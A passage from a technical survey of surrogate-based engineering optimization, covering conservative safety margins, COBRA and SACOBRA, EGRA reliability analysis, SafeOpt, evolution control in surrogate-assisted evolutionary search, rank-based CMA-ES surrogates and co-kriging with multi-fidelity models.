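If nobody will verify each design, the engineer needs predictions that err on the safe side. Picheny, Kim and colleagues compared several ways of producing them in *Conservative Predictions Using Surrogate Modeling* (2008). The simplest methods multiply every prediction by a safety factor or add a constant margin. Others fit the surrogate so that it lies above all the data, or add a margin based on the surrogate's standard error, which varies from design to design.

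Picheny and colleagues used a torque arm, a car part with seven shape variables, as their engineering example. Designers try to minimize the part's weight while keeping stress below a limit, but the study tested only the stress predictions. Picheny and colleagues fitted surrogates to the logarithm of the maximum stress in 300 finite-element analyses and tested them on 1,000 more. The kriging model's typical error was about 4%, but at its worst test design the true stress was 33% above the prediction. For a quadratic response surface, the true stress was as much as 64% above the prediction.

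Making 95% of predictions safe increased the typical error by about 80% for both surrogates. On the two-variable Branin-Hoo test function, the typical error of a polynomial surrogate doubled. This is roughly the increase expected if the errors are normal, because adding 1.645 times the typical error to every prediction multiplies the root-mean-square error by $\sqrt{1+1.645^2}=1.93$.

Such a margin adds weight. In a bar under a fixed load, stress is inversely proportional to cross-sectional area. With the torque arm's kriging errors, a margin of 1.645 typical errors would make the bar about 7% heavier, and a margin that covered the worst error among the 1,000 test designs would make it 33% heavier.

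Constant margins and margins based on the standard error gave the same trade-off between safety and accuracy on the torque arm. On the Branin-Hoo function, the constant margin did better with kriging. But the standard-error margin reduced the largest dangerous errors more in both cases, which matters more when an optimizer is likely to find them. Even with the standard-error margin, as few as 70% of predictions were safe when the target was 97%, using kriging models fitted to 17 points of the Branin-Hoo function.

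Viana, Picheny and Haftka set the safety margin from cross-validation errors in *Using cross validation to design conservative surrogates* (2010). The engineer records how far the surrogate underestimates each result in cross-validation. With 20 designs and a target of 90%, the margin is the smallest amount that would have kept 18 of the 20 predictions from being underestimates. An earlier version, *Conservative Prediction via Safety Margin* (2009), also used cross-validation to choose among ten surrogates.

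An optimizer may leave the region that cross-validation covers, and cross-validation can understate the errors even within that region. For the ceramic stress in Yeh's power module, the typical error on the test designs was almost twice the cross-validation error, assuming the stress varies as much among the test designs as among the training designs. A margin based on cross-validation would therefore have been too small.

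If Yeh had set a stress limit of 12 MPa, the designs chosen for lowest stress would have met it according to their predictions but exceeded it in simulation. Rejecting them would have required a margin of more than 2.4 MPa. The 13 extra simulations that reduced the error at such designs took about 38 hours of computing, which may be preferable to accepting the larger margin in every later design.

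A margin makes the constraint stricter, so it can't recover a good design that the surrogate wrongly rejects, such as the low-stress test design whose stress Yeh's surrogate greatly overestimated.

Later versions tie the margin more closely to where the data are. *Conservative Surrogate Model Using Weighted Kriging Variance* increases it where samples are sparse and reduces the fluctuations that make ordinary kriging intervals unreliable. In groundwater clean-up, where surrogate errors can lead to infeasible plans, Ouyang, Lu and colleagues (2017) used a conservative strategy to push the chosen plan into the feasible region. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* derives probabilistic bounds for a network that deliberately overestimates a vehicle's braking distance, because errors in that direction are safe.

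### COBRA and margins that adapt

COBRA, which Rommel Regis published in 2014, adjusts its margin $\varepsilon$ during the search. It models the objective and each constraint with radial basis functions, which give a smooth surface through all the data points but no standard error. Each round, it searches for the design with the best predicted objective among those that satisfy $\hat g_j(x)+\varepsilon\le 0$ for every modeled constraint $\hat g_j$. COBRA halves the margin after several feasible results in a row and doubles it, up to a maximum, after several infeasible ones in a row.

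Regis's COBRA method uses a margin to guard against optimistic constraint surrogates. It also requires each new design to lie at least a set distance from every tested one, to avoid repeated tests in the same place. The method cycles through a list of distances, using large ones to explore and small ones to refine the best design.

G06, one of the 24 test problems, shows how much a fixed margin can worsen the best attainable design. Its two constraints require the design to lie outside one circle and inside another, which leaves a crescent at most 0.1 wide in a search area of 87 by 100. Bagheri and colleagues found 72 feasible designs per million random ones. The lowest feasible value of the objective is −6,962, at a tip of the crescent where the circles cross. A margin of 0.5 on each constraint, about 0.003% of the range of the constraint's values, moves the tip and raises the best attainable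 value to −5,643, which is 19% worse. A margin of 0.96 leaves no acceptable design.

*Efficient Surrogate Assisted Optimization for Constrained Black-Box Problems* (Bagheri, 2015) tested COBRA-R, which adds a step to Regis's method to repair infeasible designs. One test problem was MOPTA08, which has 124 variables and 68 constraints and stands in for a real problem of reducing a car's weight while meeting safety requirements. The aim is to solve it in about 2,000 evaluations, because that many real crash simulations would take about a month. Bagheri found that results depended strongly on the list of distances, and that a shorter list gave a better car design.

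COBRA-R had also outperformed the original COBRA on the standard test problems, but mainly because its developers had tuned it by hand for each one. An engineer with a new, slow simulation can't do that. Bagheri introduced a self-adjusting version, SACOBRA, which uses the initial sample to choose the distances, rescale the variables and transform functions that are too steep for the surrogate.

In 2016, Bagheri and colleagues also let SACOBRA choose a different kind of radial basis function for each constraint. After every simulation, the program compares each candidate surrogate's prediction for the new design with the actual result, and it keeps the kind with the smallest median error over recent designs. They chose this test over cross-validation because it measures errors where the optimizer has recently searched, while cross-validation also counts errors far from the current optimum.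 Choosing surrogates this way improved SACOBRA's overall performance on the 24 problems, with at most 500 evaluations per run.

In *Self-adjusting surrogate-assisted optimization techniques for expensive constrained black box problems* (Bagheri, 2020), SACOBRA still stalled on unconstrained functions that were up to a million times more sharply curved in one direction than in another. The surrogate captured only the steepest directions, so the program chose almost random values in the others, and adding data did not help. Rescaling the function to make it equally steep in all directions reduced the final error by factors between ten and a trillion. But each rescaling takes $4d+4d^2$ extra evaluations for $d$ variables, or 440 for ten variables, almost as many as the whole budget of 500.

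### Locating the boundary itself

Manufactured parts differ slightly from their drawings, and loads vary, so engineers also want to know how often a design will exceed a limit. Estimating a failure rate of one in 1,000 to within about 10% by random sampling takes roughly 100,000 samples, far too many for a slow simulation. Older methods found the single most probable combination of conditions that would cause failure and approximated the limit near it with a simple surface. Bichon, Eldred and colleagues, in *Multimodal Reliability Assessment for Complex Engineering Applications using Sequential Kriging Optimization*, point out that these methods are inaccurate when the limit is strongly curved or a design can fail in several ways.

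Their method, efficient global reliability analysis (EGRA), uses kriging to locate the whole boundary between safe and failed conditions. A surrogate used to count failures needs to be accurate only near that boundary, because elsewhere even a large error leaves a sample on the correct side. EGRA therefore chooses each simulation by the expected feasibility function. If $G$ is the uncertain response at $x$, with prediction $\hat g$ and standard error $s$, and $z$ is the limit, this is

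$$EF(x)=E\big[\max(2s-|G-z|,\,0)\big].$$

The function is large where the response is probably close to the limit and the surrogate's prediction has a large standard error, $s$. A point on the predicted boundary scores $1.22s$, and a point whose predicted response is two standard errors from the limit scores $0.38s$. If $s$ is 0.1 at the first point and 1 at the second, EGRA tests the second, because it scores 0.38 and the first scores 0.12. The search stops when the highest score is small. The engineer then runs the random samples on the surrogate.

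EGRA is now in general engineering software, including COMSOL's *Reliability Analysis*. A later version, *mfEGRA* (2019), combines the slow simulation with faster models and chooses which one to run and where. These methods make the surrogate accurate along the boundary, which removes the errors an optimizer would exploit there. But they run simulations on parts of the boundary far from any good design, which can be wasteful when the engineer wants only the best one.

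### When the tests themselves must be safe

Testing an infeasible setting on a physical system can destroy a machine or hurt a patient, whereas simulating an infeasible design wastes computing time. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, a method for problems in which the performance measured in every test must stay above a safety threshold $h$. The engineer begins with at least one setting already known to be safe. A Gaussian process (the model behind kriging) then gives lower and upper confidence bounds on performance at each setting.

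SafeOpt also assumes a known limit $L$ on how fast performance can change. If $l(x)$ is the lower bound at a safe setting $x$, then a nearby setting $x'$ is also safe when

$$l(x)-L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert\ge h .$$

For example, with a threshold of 0, a lower bound of 3 and $L=2$, every setting within 1.5 units is safe. SafeOpt then identifies the safe settings that might be the best and those whose results might enlarge the safe set. It tests the most uncertain of these, updates the bounds and repeats.

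Sui and colleagues proved that SafeOpt, if its assumptions hold, stays safe with high probability and approaches the best setting it can reach through safe ones. They tried it on film recommendation and therapeutic electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause applied it to a drone's flight controller, where a bad setting could cause a crash.

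The guarantee holds only if the assumptions about smoothness and noise are correct. If performance in the example can actually fall by 4 per unit instead of 2, a setting 1.5 units away that SafeOpt classifies as safe could have a performance of −3. An engineer who chooses a larger $L$ to be careful gets a smaller safe set and slower progress. SafeOpt also can't cross an unsafe gap to reach a better region.

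Later methods try to make fewer assumptions. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* avoids the separate rate limit and the fixed grid of settings that many earlier methods require. It chooses among safe tests by how much information each is expected to provide, but it still relies on the Gaussian process to predict which tests are safe.

### Simulations that crash

Some designs make the simulation fail without returning any value, as happens with some wings in *WingBench*. Engineers call this a hidden constraint, because no output shows how close a design is to failure. If they drop a failed run from the data, the kriging standard error at that design stays as large as before, so expected improvement may select it again, and a deterministic simulation will crash again. Giving failed designs a very poor artificial value prevents this, but the abrupt jump in the data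 can distort the surrogate's predictions for good designs nearby.

A classifier avoids both problems. The engineer labels each run as completed or failed, trains a model to predict the chance of completion, and multiplies expected improvement by that chance. The engineer fits the objective's surrogate only to the completed runs. But until a run fails, the classifier has no examples of failure, so it can't steer the search away from a region where every design will fail.

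Schreiter and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, used a Gaussian-process classifier to separate safe from unsafe regions while a program learned about a system. They derived an upper bound on the probability of failure and tested the method on balancing an inverted pendulum. They wanted to avoid unsafe tests, but the same kind of classifier can predict which simulations will fail.

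Evidence that classifiers improve optimization is mixed. In a review of earlier work, Bagheri describes an evolutionary search by Poloczek and Kramer that used a support vector machine to predict feasibility. The classifier slightly improved results on some test functions and worsened them on others. Basudhar and colleagues combined a similar classifier with efficient global optimization and reported good results, but they did not compare their method with other ways of handling constraints.

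When the simulation returns a constraint value, a classifier discards useful information, since it gives the same label to a part at 50% of its stress limit and one at 99%. When the simulation crashes, the label can still mislead, because the design may be physically impossible or the program may have failed to build a usable mesh around a good shape. In the second case, the classifier learns to avoid designs that might have been among the best, and the engineer will find out only by repairing the mesh and rerunning the simulation.

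## Evolutionary search with approximate fitness, from 2000

Evolutionary search keeps a population of designs, creates new ones by randomly altering or combining the best, and repeats this for many generations. It needs no gradients and works on functions with jumps or many local minima, but one run can take thousands of evaluations, so engineers began to score most designs with a surrogate. Researchers in this field call each design an individual and its score its fitness.

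### Convergence on false optima

In *On Evolutionary Optimization with Approximate Fitness Functions*, Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2000) studied evolutionary searches in which a neural network estimates the fitness. In a related patent application, *Approximate fitness functions*, Jin and Sendhoff (2002) describe experiments on two standard test functions. The Ackley function is a broad bowl covered in ripples, with a minimum of zero at the origin. The Rosenbrock function is a long curved valley with an almost flat floor.

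Jin and Sendhoff trained a network with one hidden layer of 20 nodes on 600 designs from an earlier evolutionary run on the two-variable Ackley function. This imitated an engineer who has only data from previous projects. The search converged on a false minimum of the network near (1, −4), where the true value is 8.8. For the Rosenbrock function, they used 150 designs from an earlier run. The network made one arm of the function's valley almost flat, and the network's lowest point lay where the true value is very large.

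Adding 150 random designs to the training data removed the false minima from both networks. With 12 variables, Jin and Sendhoff added 450 random designs to 1,000 others, and the networks fitted their training data well, but the search still converged wrongly on both functions. In two variables, 150 designs are as dense as a grid with 12 values per variable, while 450 designs in 12 variables are sparser than a grid with two values per variable.

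### Testing part of each generation

Jin and colleagues' remedy was evolution control, which uses the high-fidelity evaluation for part of the search. In individual-based control, the engineer tests some designs in every generation and scores the rest with the surrogate. In generation-based control, the engineer tests the whole population, but only in some generations.

Jin and Sendhoff tried individual-based control on the 12-variable functions. In each generation, three parents produced 12 offspring, and the best three offspring became the next parents. The table shows how many of the 12 they had to test for the search to end near the true optimum, averaged over ten runs. They don't label every number with its strategy, but the lower ones presumably come from testing the offspring predicted to be best, which they report worked much better than testing random ones.

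| Designs tested in each generation | Ackley | Rosenbrock |
|---|---|---|
| Random, network not retrained | 9 of 12 | Not given |
| Best predicted, network not retrained | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Best predicted, network retrained on the results | About 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

On the Ackley function, the search needed far fewer tests to report the correct fitness for its final design than to find a good design. Two tests per generation were enough to report the fitness correctly if the network was retrained, but the final design was still poor.

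Random testing works so badly because it often misses designs that the surrogate overrates. If the surrogate greatly overrates one of the 12 offspring, testing six at random misses that design half the time, and testing nine misses it a quarter of the time. Testing the designs with the best predicted fitness nearly always catches it, because the error has put it at the top of the list. But this strategy misses a good design that the surrogate underrates, because that design stays at the bottom and is never tested.

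Another option is to test the designs whose predictions are most uncertain. Volz, Rudolph and Naujoks (2016), in *Surrogate-Assisted Partial Order-based Evolutionary Optimisation*, also consider how clearly the designs differ. If two designs have predictions of 4 and 7, each with a standard error of 0.2, their order is almost certain, so a test is unnecessary. If the predictions are 4.0 and 4.1 with the same standard errors, only a test can show which design should survive. The paper's variants of this method differ in how much risk of a wrong choice they accept, but all depend on the surrogate's error estimates.

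A program can also group similar offspring into clusters and test the one closest to each cluster's centre. This spreads the tests across the population and gives the surrogate more varied training data. But the central design may not be the best or the most overrated in its cluster, so a false optimum can go untested.

### Testing whole generations

Individual-based control may save no time if the engineer can run simulations in parallel. With 12 computers, testing six designs in each generation takes as long as testing all 12. Testing all 12 in every other generation halves the simulation time.

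The simplest rule is to test a generation at fixed intervals, or whenever the search has converged on the surrogate. Jin, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (2005), warns that a fixed interval can make the search oscillate strongly, because the surrogate's accuracy may change a great deal during a run. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) instead let the surrogate's recent accuracy set the frequency. Their algorithm divides the run into cycles of equal length. In cycle $k$, it tests every design in $\eta_k$ of the generations and uses the network in the others. It then calculates an error $E_k$ from the differences between predicted and true fitness in the tested generations, and sets the number of generations to test in the next cycle:

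$$\eta_{k+1}=\eta_{\min}+\left\lfloor\frac{E_k}{E_{\max}}\,(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\right\rfloor .$$

The brackets mean rounding down, and $E_{\max}$ is the largest error the engineer will allow. Suppose the algorithm must test between one and eight of the ten generations in each cycle. If the error is half the allowed maximum, the algorithm tests $1+\lfloor 3.5\rfloor=4$ generations in the next cycle. The minimum is usually one, so that there is always a recent measurement of the error. The cycle must also be short, because the population may move into a region where the old measurement no longer applies.

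Like a trust-region method, this method measures the surrogate's error where the search currently is. When the error is large, it tests more often, whereas a trust-region method shortens the step.

At the end of each cycle, the algorithm retrains the network, giving the most weight to designs similar to those the search is likely to produce next. It takes these weights from the probability distribution that the search uses to generate offspring.

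Jin and Sendhoff applied the method to the cross-section of a turbine blade. They wanted a low pressure loss and an outflow angle close to a set value, and they trained one network for each. Starting from an existing blade, the search ran for 185 generations and called the flow solver 874 times. Without a surrogate, that many calls would have been enough for about 73 generations.

| | Pressure loss | Outflow angle |
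|---|---|---|
| 185 generations with networks and flow solver | 0.110 | 69.52 |
| 73 generations with flow solver only | 0.113 | 69.51 |

The results are almost the same, but the search with networks had converged after about 120 generations. Jin and Sendhoff report that this saved over 30% of the computing time. That is a modest saving for one blade, and they describe only one run of each kind.

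### Pre-selection

In pre-selection, the program uses the surrogate only to choose which offspring to test. It generates more offspring than it will test, discards those with poor predictions, tests the rest, and chooses parents from the tested designs. A design whose predicted fitness is too high can waste a test, but it can't become a parent based on its prediction alone.

Gräning, Jin and Sendhoff, in *Efficient Evolutionary Optimization Using Individual-based Evolution Control and Neural Networks* (2005), compared pre-selection with three other individual-based schemes.

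| Scheme | Offspring | Tested | Designs tested | Parents chosen from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 12 | 12 | All | All offspring |
| Pre-selection | 24 | 12 | Best predicted | Tested designs only |
| Best strategy | 12 | 6 | Best predicted | All offspring |
| Clustering | 12 | 6 | Nearest each cluster's centre | All offspring |
| Clustering with best strategy | 12 | 6 | Best predicted in each cluster | All offspring |

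Gräning and colleagues ran each scheme 20 times on each of three ten-variable functions, with 1,200 true evaluations per run. They trained the network on only the latest 50 results, to make it accurate near the current population.

On the sphere function, a smooth bowl, every scheme except the "best strategy" did significantly better than the search without a surrogate. On the Rosenbrock function, no scheme did significantly better than that search when the network had a fixed structure, perhaps because its four hidden neurons were too few to represent the function's valley. Letting a genetic algorithm adjust the network's structure during the search improved most of the results. On the Ackley function, the schemes generally did well, but their results varied widely from run to run. Only pre-selection was consistent, beating the search without a surrogate in almost all of its 20 runs.

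One possible reason is that the other schemes compare predicted values with true ones when they choose parents. Suppose the aim is a low value, and the surrogate underestimates all the current designs by 3. The best strategy tests a design with a prediction of 4, and its true value is 7. An untested design with a prediction of 5 now ranks ahead of it, although its true value is 8. Retraining the surrogate reduces the problem but may not remove it. Pre-selection avoids it by choosing parents only from designs whose true values are known.

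However, pre-selection tests as many designs per generation as a search without a surrogate. A budget of 1,200 evaluations therefore allows about 100 generations, compared with about 200 for the schemes that test six designs. Pre-selection saves evaluations only if the surrogate picks better offspring than random selection would. If the surrogate's predictions are pure noise, the search behaves like one without a surrogate, and if they are systematically wrong, it can do worse.

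Michael Emmerich and colleagues combined pre-selection with kriging in 2002. According to Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2013), in *Intensive Surrogate Model Exploitation in Self-adaptive Surrogate-assisted CMA-ES (saACM-ES)*, Emmerich's group produced 100 offspring per generation and tested the ten with the lowest values of the lower confidence bound, $\hat y-\rho s$. Setting $\rho$ to 1 instead of 0 improved results on functions with many valleys and did no harm on functions with one. Ulmer, Streichert and Zell confirmed this in *Evolution Strategies assisted by Gaussian Processes* (2003).

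A year later, in *Evolution Strategies with Controlled Model Assistance*, Ulmer and colleagues had the algorithm adjust the number of offspring screened with the surrogate. A larger pool gives the surrogate more influence. On the sphere function, where their surrogate was accurate, performance kept improving as they enlarged the pool from 100 to 400. But an engineer can't know in advance how accurate the surrogate will be, so the algorithm measured its quality after each generation and resized the pool accordingly.

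### Why the ranking can matter more than the values

The surrogate's only job was to pick the right offspring, so Ulmer and colleagues did not measure its quality by the size of its errors. Suppose three designs have true values of 1.0, 1.2 and 3.0, and the lowest is best. A surrogate that predicts 11.0, 11.2 and 13.0 is off by 10 on every design but still ranks them correctly. One that predicts 1.15, 1.05 and 3.0 is never off by more than 0.15, but it picks the second design instead of the first.

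Their quality score compares the surrogate's top five of the 35 tested designs with the true top five. Each design in both groups adds 35 points minus its true rank, so the best design adds 34 points and the fifth-best adds 30. A perfect surrogate scores 160, and random choice averages 22.9. The program enlarges the pool when the score is above 22.9 and shrinks it when the score is below. Mean squared error has no comparable reference level, so an error of 0.15 alone does not show whether the surrogate is better than chance.

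On the sphere function, the program kept enlarging the pool and clearly beat a version with a fixed pool of 70, but its advantage on the Rosenbrock function was slight. When Ulmer and colleagues switched random noise on and off during a run, the pool shrank during the noisy periods and grew again afterwards. One weakness of the score is that it measures the surrogate only on designs that passed pre-selection, so it gives no direct information about good offspring the surrogate discarded.

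A correct ranking is enough only when all the designs being compared have scores from the same source. If some have true values and others have predictions, a constant error can change the order, as in the example of the best strategy. Constraints also depend on actual values, so a surrogate that underestimates every stress by 20% ranks the designs perfectly by stress but can accept some that will break.

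### Rank-based surrogates in CMA-ES

The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES), one of the most successful evolutionary algorithms, draws its offspring from a normal distribution. After each generation, it moves the centre of the distribution towards the best offspring and stretches the distribution in directions that have led to improvement. It uses only the offspring's ranking by fitness, so replacing every fitness value with its logarithm, for example, would not change the search.

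An ordinary surrogate loses this property because it fits the values themselves. Jones and colleagues had to take the logarithm of the Goldstein–Price function before kriging gave reliable standard errors. Loshchilov and colleagues avoid the problem by training a ranking support vector machine, which learns from the order of the tested designs and predicts only the order of new ones. They also rescale the variables to match the current shape of the CMA-ES distribution, so the surrogate measures distance as the search does.

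Their algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Fit the ranking surrogate to recently tested designs.
2. Run CMA-ES on the surrogate for $\hat n$ generations.
3. Run CMA-ES for one generation on the true function.
4. Count the pairs of newly tested designs that the surrogate put in the wrong order, and lower $\hat n$ if the error has risen.

This is generation-based control with a rank-based measure of error. Twelve new designs form 66 pairs, so if the surrogate ranks ten pairs in the wrong order, the error is 15%. Random guessing would give 50%. The algorithm averages the error over several rounds and stops using the surrogate when the average reaches 45%.

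The original version, from 2012, was usually two to four times as fast as CMA-ES on functions with one valley, counting only true evaluations. In 2013, Loshchilov and colleagues tested two ways of using the surrogate more heavily. Running more generations on it brought moderate gains but made failure more likely, because a search that stays too long on an inaccurate surrogate slowly turns into a random walk. Generating many more offspring per surrogate generation worked better. The new version was about six times as fast as an improved form of CMA-ES on a stretched bowl-shaped function with 20 variables, and about 3.5 times as fast on the Rosenbrock function. On functions with many valleys, it did about as well as the 2012 version.

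Even the larger population could make the search diverge, including on functions with one valley. With fewer than ten variables, some of the many offspring land far from the training data, and the surrogate may rank them highly by mistake. Loshchilov and colleagues therefore use the larger population only when the measured error is low enough to allow at least four generations on the surrogate.

They also report that on the 20-variable Rosenbrock function, the method was no faster than BFGS, a gradient-based method from 1970, and slightly slower than NEWUOA, a trust-region program. Rescaling the function can slow both of those badly, but it doesn't affect a method based on ranks. An earlier surrogate-assisted method, which optimized a Gaussian process near the best design and then tested the result, did much worse. On the 32-variable Rosenbrock function, it needed more than 2.5 times as many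 evaluations as plain CMA-ES, possibly because it had too little training data.

Yang and Arnold (2019), in *A Surrogate Model Assisted (1+1)-ES with Increased Exploitation of the Model*, examined the same choice in a simpler search with one parent and one offspring. The program scores many trial steps with the surrogate and averages the best few into one. It tests the resulting design only if the surrogate predicts an improvement, and replaces the parent only if the test confirms the improvement. Choosing from more trial steps brings the search closer to the surrogate's own optimum. Yang and Arnold first calculated the gain assuming that the surrogate's errors at different designs are independent. The gain with real Gaussian-process surrogates was considerable, but smaller than calculated.

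### When surrogate error helps

Surrogate error can lead the search to a false optimum, but it can also speed the search up. Ong, Zhou and Lim (2006) called the first effect the curse of uncertainty and the second the blessing, in *Curse and Blessing of Uncertainty in Evolutionary Algorithm Using Approximation*.

An inaccurate surrogate can help a search by smoothing a rugged function. Suppose the true function is $x^2+10(1-\cos 2\pi x)$, a bowl with a valley near every whole number. A search that has settled at $x=3$, where the value is 9, has to cross a ridge of about 26 at $x=2.5$ to reach the valley at $x=2$, where the value is 4. A quadratic surrogate fitted to evenly spread designs between −5 and 5 is close to $x^2+10$. It is wrong by about 10 in every valley, but it has no ridges and its minimum is at the true optimum, $x=0$. A surrogate that reproduced every ridge would be far more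 accurate but could leave the search stuck at $x=3$.

Surrogate error can also preserve diversity. If the surrogate sometimes ranks a mediocre design too highly, that design may become a parent and keep part of the population away from the region around the current best design. De Ath and colleagues similarly explain the success of plain predictions in large spaces by arguing that an inaccurate surrogate makes the search explore by accident.

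The smoothing works only if the best valley lies near the bottom of the overall bowl. If the function in the example had a narrow valley at $x=4$ with a value of −5, the quadratic would hide it. Jin writes in his survey that building a smooth surrogate with its optimum in the right place is generally difficult. He considers it more realistic to begin with a very smooth surrogate and add detail as the search proceeds.

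Trying to eliminate all surrogate error, or testing every step, may therefore be a mistake. In the example, a program that tested every design and kept only improvements would reject the design at 2.5. A program that ran several generations on the quadratic before testing could reach 2 and find a real improvement there. An engineer can tolerate errors during the search if true evaluations decide which design to keep at the end.

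### Recent methods

Current methods combine these ideas in different ways. *GPSAF* (2022) adds a surrogate to any population-based algorithm, with one phase for exploration and another for exploiting the surrogate. It clusters candidates and picks between them in a randomized knockout tournament, so a design with a slightly worse prediction can still win. Adding the surrogate improved performance in tests of several well-known algorithms with at most 300 evaluations.

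Hao, Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Model Uncertainty in Evolutionary Optimization and Bayesian Optimization*, conclude that estimating the surrogate's uncertainty is critical in Bayesian optimization but not essential in evolutionary search. A likely reason is that random changes to the offspring already make an evolutionary search explore. In Bayesian optimization, the infill criterion alone determines the next design, and without an uncertainty term the search can keep producing near-duplicates, as Rehbach and colleagues observed on problems with two or three variables. Emmerich's and Ulmer's results suggest that uncertainty can still be useful in evolutionary search when the function has many valleys.

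Some engineers still run the entire search on the surrogate, as Yeh did for the power module in 2026. Testing six designs in each of 100 generations would have taken more than 70 days of computing, compared with less than three days for Yeh's 23 extra simulations.

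## Surrogates that contain physics, from 2000

A network fitted only to data may predict that a surface transmits more power than reaches it, and an optimizer maximizing transmission will tend to select those designs. Engineers can rule out such errors by building a known physical law into the surrogate, or by learning only the part of the problem that no formula covers. But a prediction that obeys the law can still be wrong, and so can the physical model.

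### A cheap model plus a learned correction

In 2000, the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to combine a slow, accurate simulation with a fast, less accurate one. As in space mapping, the fast model supplies the physics, but their method also gives a standard error. It treats the accurate output $f_e$ as a multiple of the cheap output $f_c$ plus a discrepancy $\delta$:

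$$f_e(x)=\rho f_c(x)+\delta(x).$$

Both $f_c$ and $\delta$ are Gaussian processes. The engineer runs the cheap model on many designs and the accurate model on a few of the same ones. The differences between the accurate results and $\rho$ times the cheap results are the data on the discrepancy, and the engineer estimates $\rho$ along with the discrepancy's other parameters by maximum likelihood. The prediction and its squared standard error are then

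$$\hat y=\rho\,\hat y_c+\hat\delta,\qquad s^2=\rho^2s_c^2+s_\delta^2 .$$

With plenty of low-fidelity data, $s_c$ is small and most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the discrepancy. The method assumes that the accurate simulation is correct, so once its result for a design is known, the low-fidelity result for that design adds no information.

Engineers call this co-kriging. Forrester, Sóbester and Keane (2007), in *Multi-fidelity optimization via surrogate modelling*, combined it with expected improvement and illustrated it with two functions of one variable between 0 and 1:

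$$f_e=(6x-2)^2\sin(12x-4),\qquad f_c=\tfrac12 f_e+10x .$$

The accurate function has its minimum of −6.0 at $x=0.76$. The cheap one is lowest at $x=0.09$, where the true value is only −0.5, so an engineer who optimized the cheap model alone would miss the best design. Rearranging the second formula gives $f_e=2f_c-20x$. With $\rho=2$, the discrepancy is therefore a straight line, which is much easier to learn than a function with several bends. Co-kriging on 11 cheap results and four accurate ones came very close to the true function, while ordinary kriging on the four accurate results did badly.

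The scale factor is essential here because subtracting the unscaled low-fidelity output would leave $\tfrac12 f_e-10x$, which bends as often as the original function.

### When the cheap model misleads

Forrester and colleagues note that co-kriging works only if the difference between the fast and accurate models is simpler to model than the accurate function itself. Suppose the true function is $(x-2)^2$ between 0 and 4, and the fast model adds a ripple, $0.5\cos 2\pi x$, perhaps because its mesh is coarse. The engineer runs the accurate model at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ripple peaks at each of these points, so the fast model's result is 0.5 too high at all of them.

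Co-kriging then estimates a scale factor of 1 and a constant discrepancy of −0.5, with no uncertainty about either. The corrected model has false optima near $x=1.5$ and $x=2.5$, where it predicts about −0.8 and the true value is about 0.2. A parabola through the five accurate results would have matched the true function exactly. Verifying the design at $x=1.5$ would expose the error, but the standard error does not reveal it beforehand.

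Engineers often judge a cheap model by its correlation with the accurate one. *Finding Efficient Trade-offs in Multi-Fidelity Response Surface Modeling* (2021) cites earlier advice that the correlation should exceed 0.9, but warns that a high correlation doesn't guarantee a benefit. The correlation is 0.96 in the ripple example, and only 0.79 in the example from Forrester and colleagues, measured at the 11 points where the cheap model was sampled. Co-kriging depends on how simple the difference between the two models is, which correlation doesn't measure.

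Forrester and colleagues also tested the method on an airliner wing with four variables: area, aspect ratio, sweep and inboard taper. The fast code estimated drag in 0.6 seconds from curves fitted to earlier wings, and the accurate one solved simplified flow equations in about two minutes. Both codes showed the same general trend, but the best wing according to the accurate code did not follow it. The table gives averages over five searches.

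| | Accurate runs completed | Accurate runs failed | Cheap runs | Best drag divided by dynamic pressure (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kriging | 119 | 40 | 0 | 2.621 |
| Co-kriging | 79 | 27 | 185 | 2.556 |

Co-kriging needed a third fewer runs of the accurate model than kriging and found a slightly better wing. Its runs of the fast model took less than two minutes in total. The two surrogates were almost equally accurate at the start, and Forrester and colleagues attribute the difference to the later tests. Kriging's large standard errors spread these tests widely, while the extra data from the fast model let co-kriging concentrate them among good designs.

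The benefit of adding low-fidelity data varies by problem. *A survey on multi-fidelity surrogates for simulators with functional outputs* (2024) reports a benchmark in which surrogates that used only high-fidelity data never ranked first. They did about as well as the others when data were scarce or the high- and low-fidelity models were poorly correlated, and in an airfoil problem, adding low-fidelity data made one of the multi-fidelity methods worse.

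Statisticians have also relaxed the original assumptions. *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments* (2012) lets $\rho$ vary with the design, which helps if the low-fidelity model is more reliable for some designs than for others. *A graphical multi-fidelity Gaussian process model* (2021) handles simulators that simplify the physics in different ways and so can't be ranked from worst to best.

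### Deciding which model to run

An engineer with two models has to choose which one to run next as well as which design to test. Huang, Allen and colleagues (2006), in *Sequential kriging optimization using multiple-fidelity evaluations*, made both choices with one criterion. For simulations without noise, it multiplies a design's expected improvement by the correlation between the chosen model's output and the accurate model's output, and by how many times faster the chosen model runs than the accurate one. If the faster model takes a tenth as long and the correlation is 0.9, running it scores nine times as high as running the accurate model for the same design. Huang and colleagues report an appreciable saving on test functions and a metal-forming problem.

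Overestimating the correlation can ruin this calculation. If the true correlation is 0.05, the low-fidelity run in the example should score half as much as the accurate one, not nine times as much. *Multi-Fidelity Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization* (2022) reports a related failure on a test function for water flow through a borehole. Its main experiment left out two heavily biased low-fidelity sources. When the researchers included them, the search converged to an incorrect solution.

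*Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources* (2022) found that leading methods can fail when the low-fidelity sources are poor. It proposes rMFBO, an addition to existing methods that limits, with high probability, how much worse the search can do than one using only the accurate source. *Best Practices for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization in Materials and Molecular Research* (2024) offers a simpler precaution, which is to use the first samples to check whether the low-fidelity data improve predictions of the accurate results. This check needs accurate results at varied designs, because the ripple example would pass a check made only at whole numbers.

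### Learning only the unknown part

Engineers often know part of the objective exactly. A material's specific stiffness, for example, is its stiffness divided by its density. A designer may need expensive experiments to measure these two properties but doesn't need a surrogate to learn how to divide. Astudillo and Frazier (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization of Composite Functions*, write such an objective as

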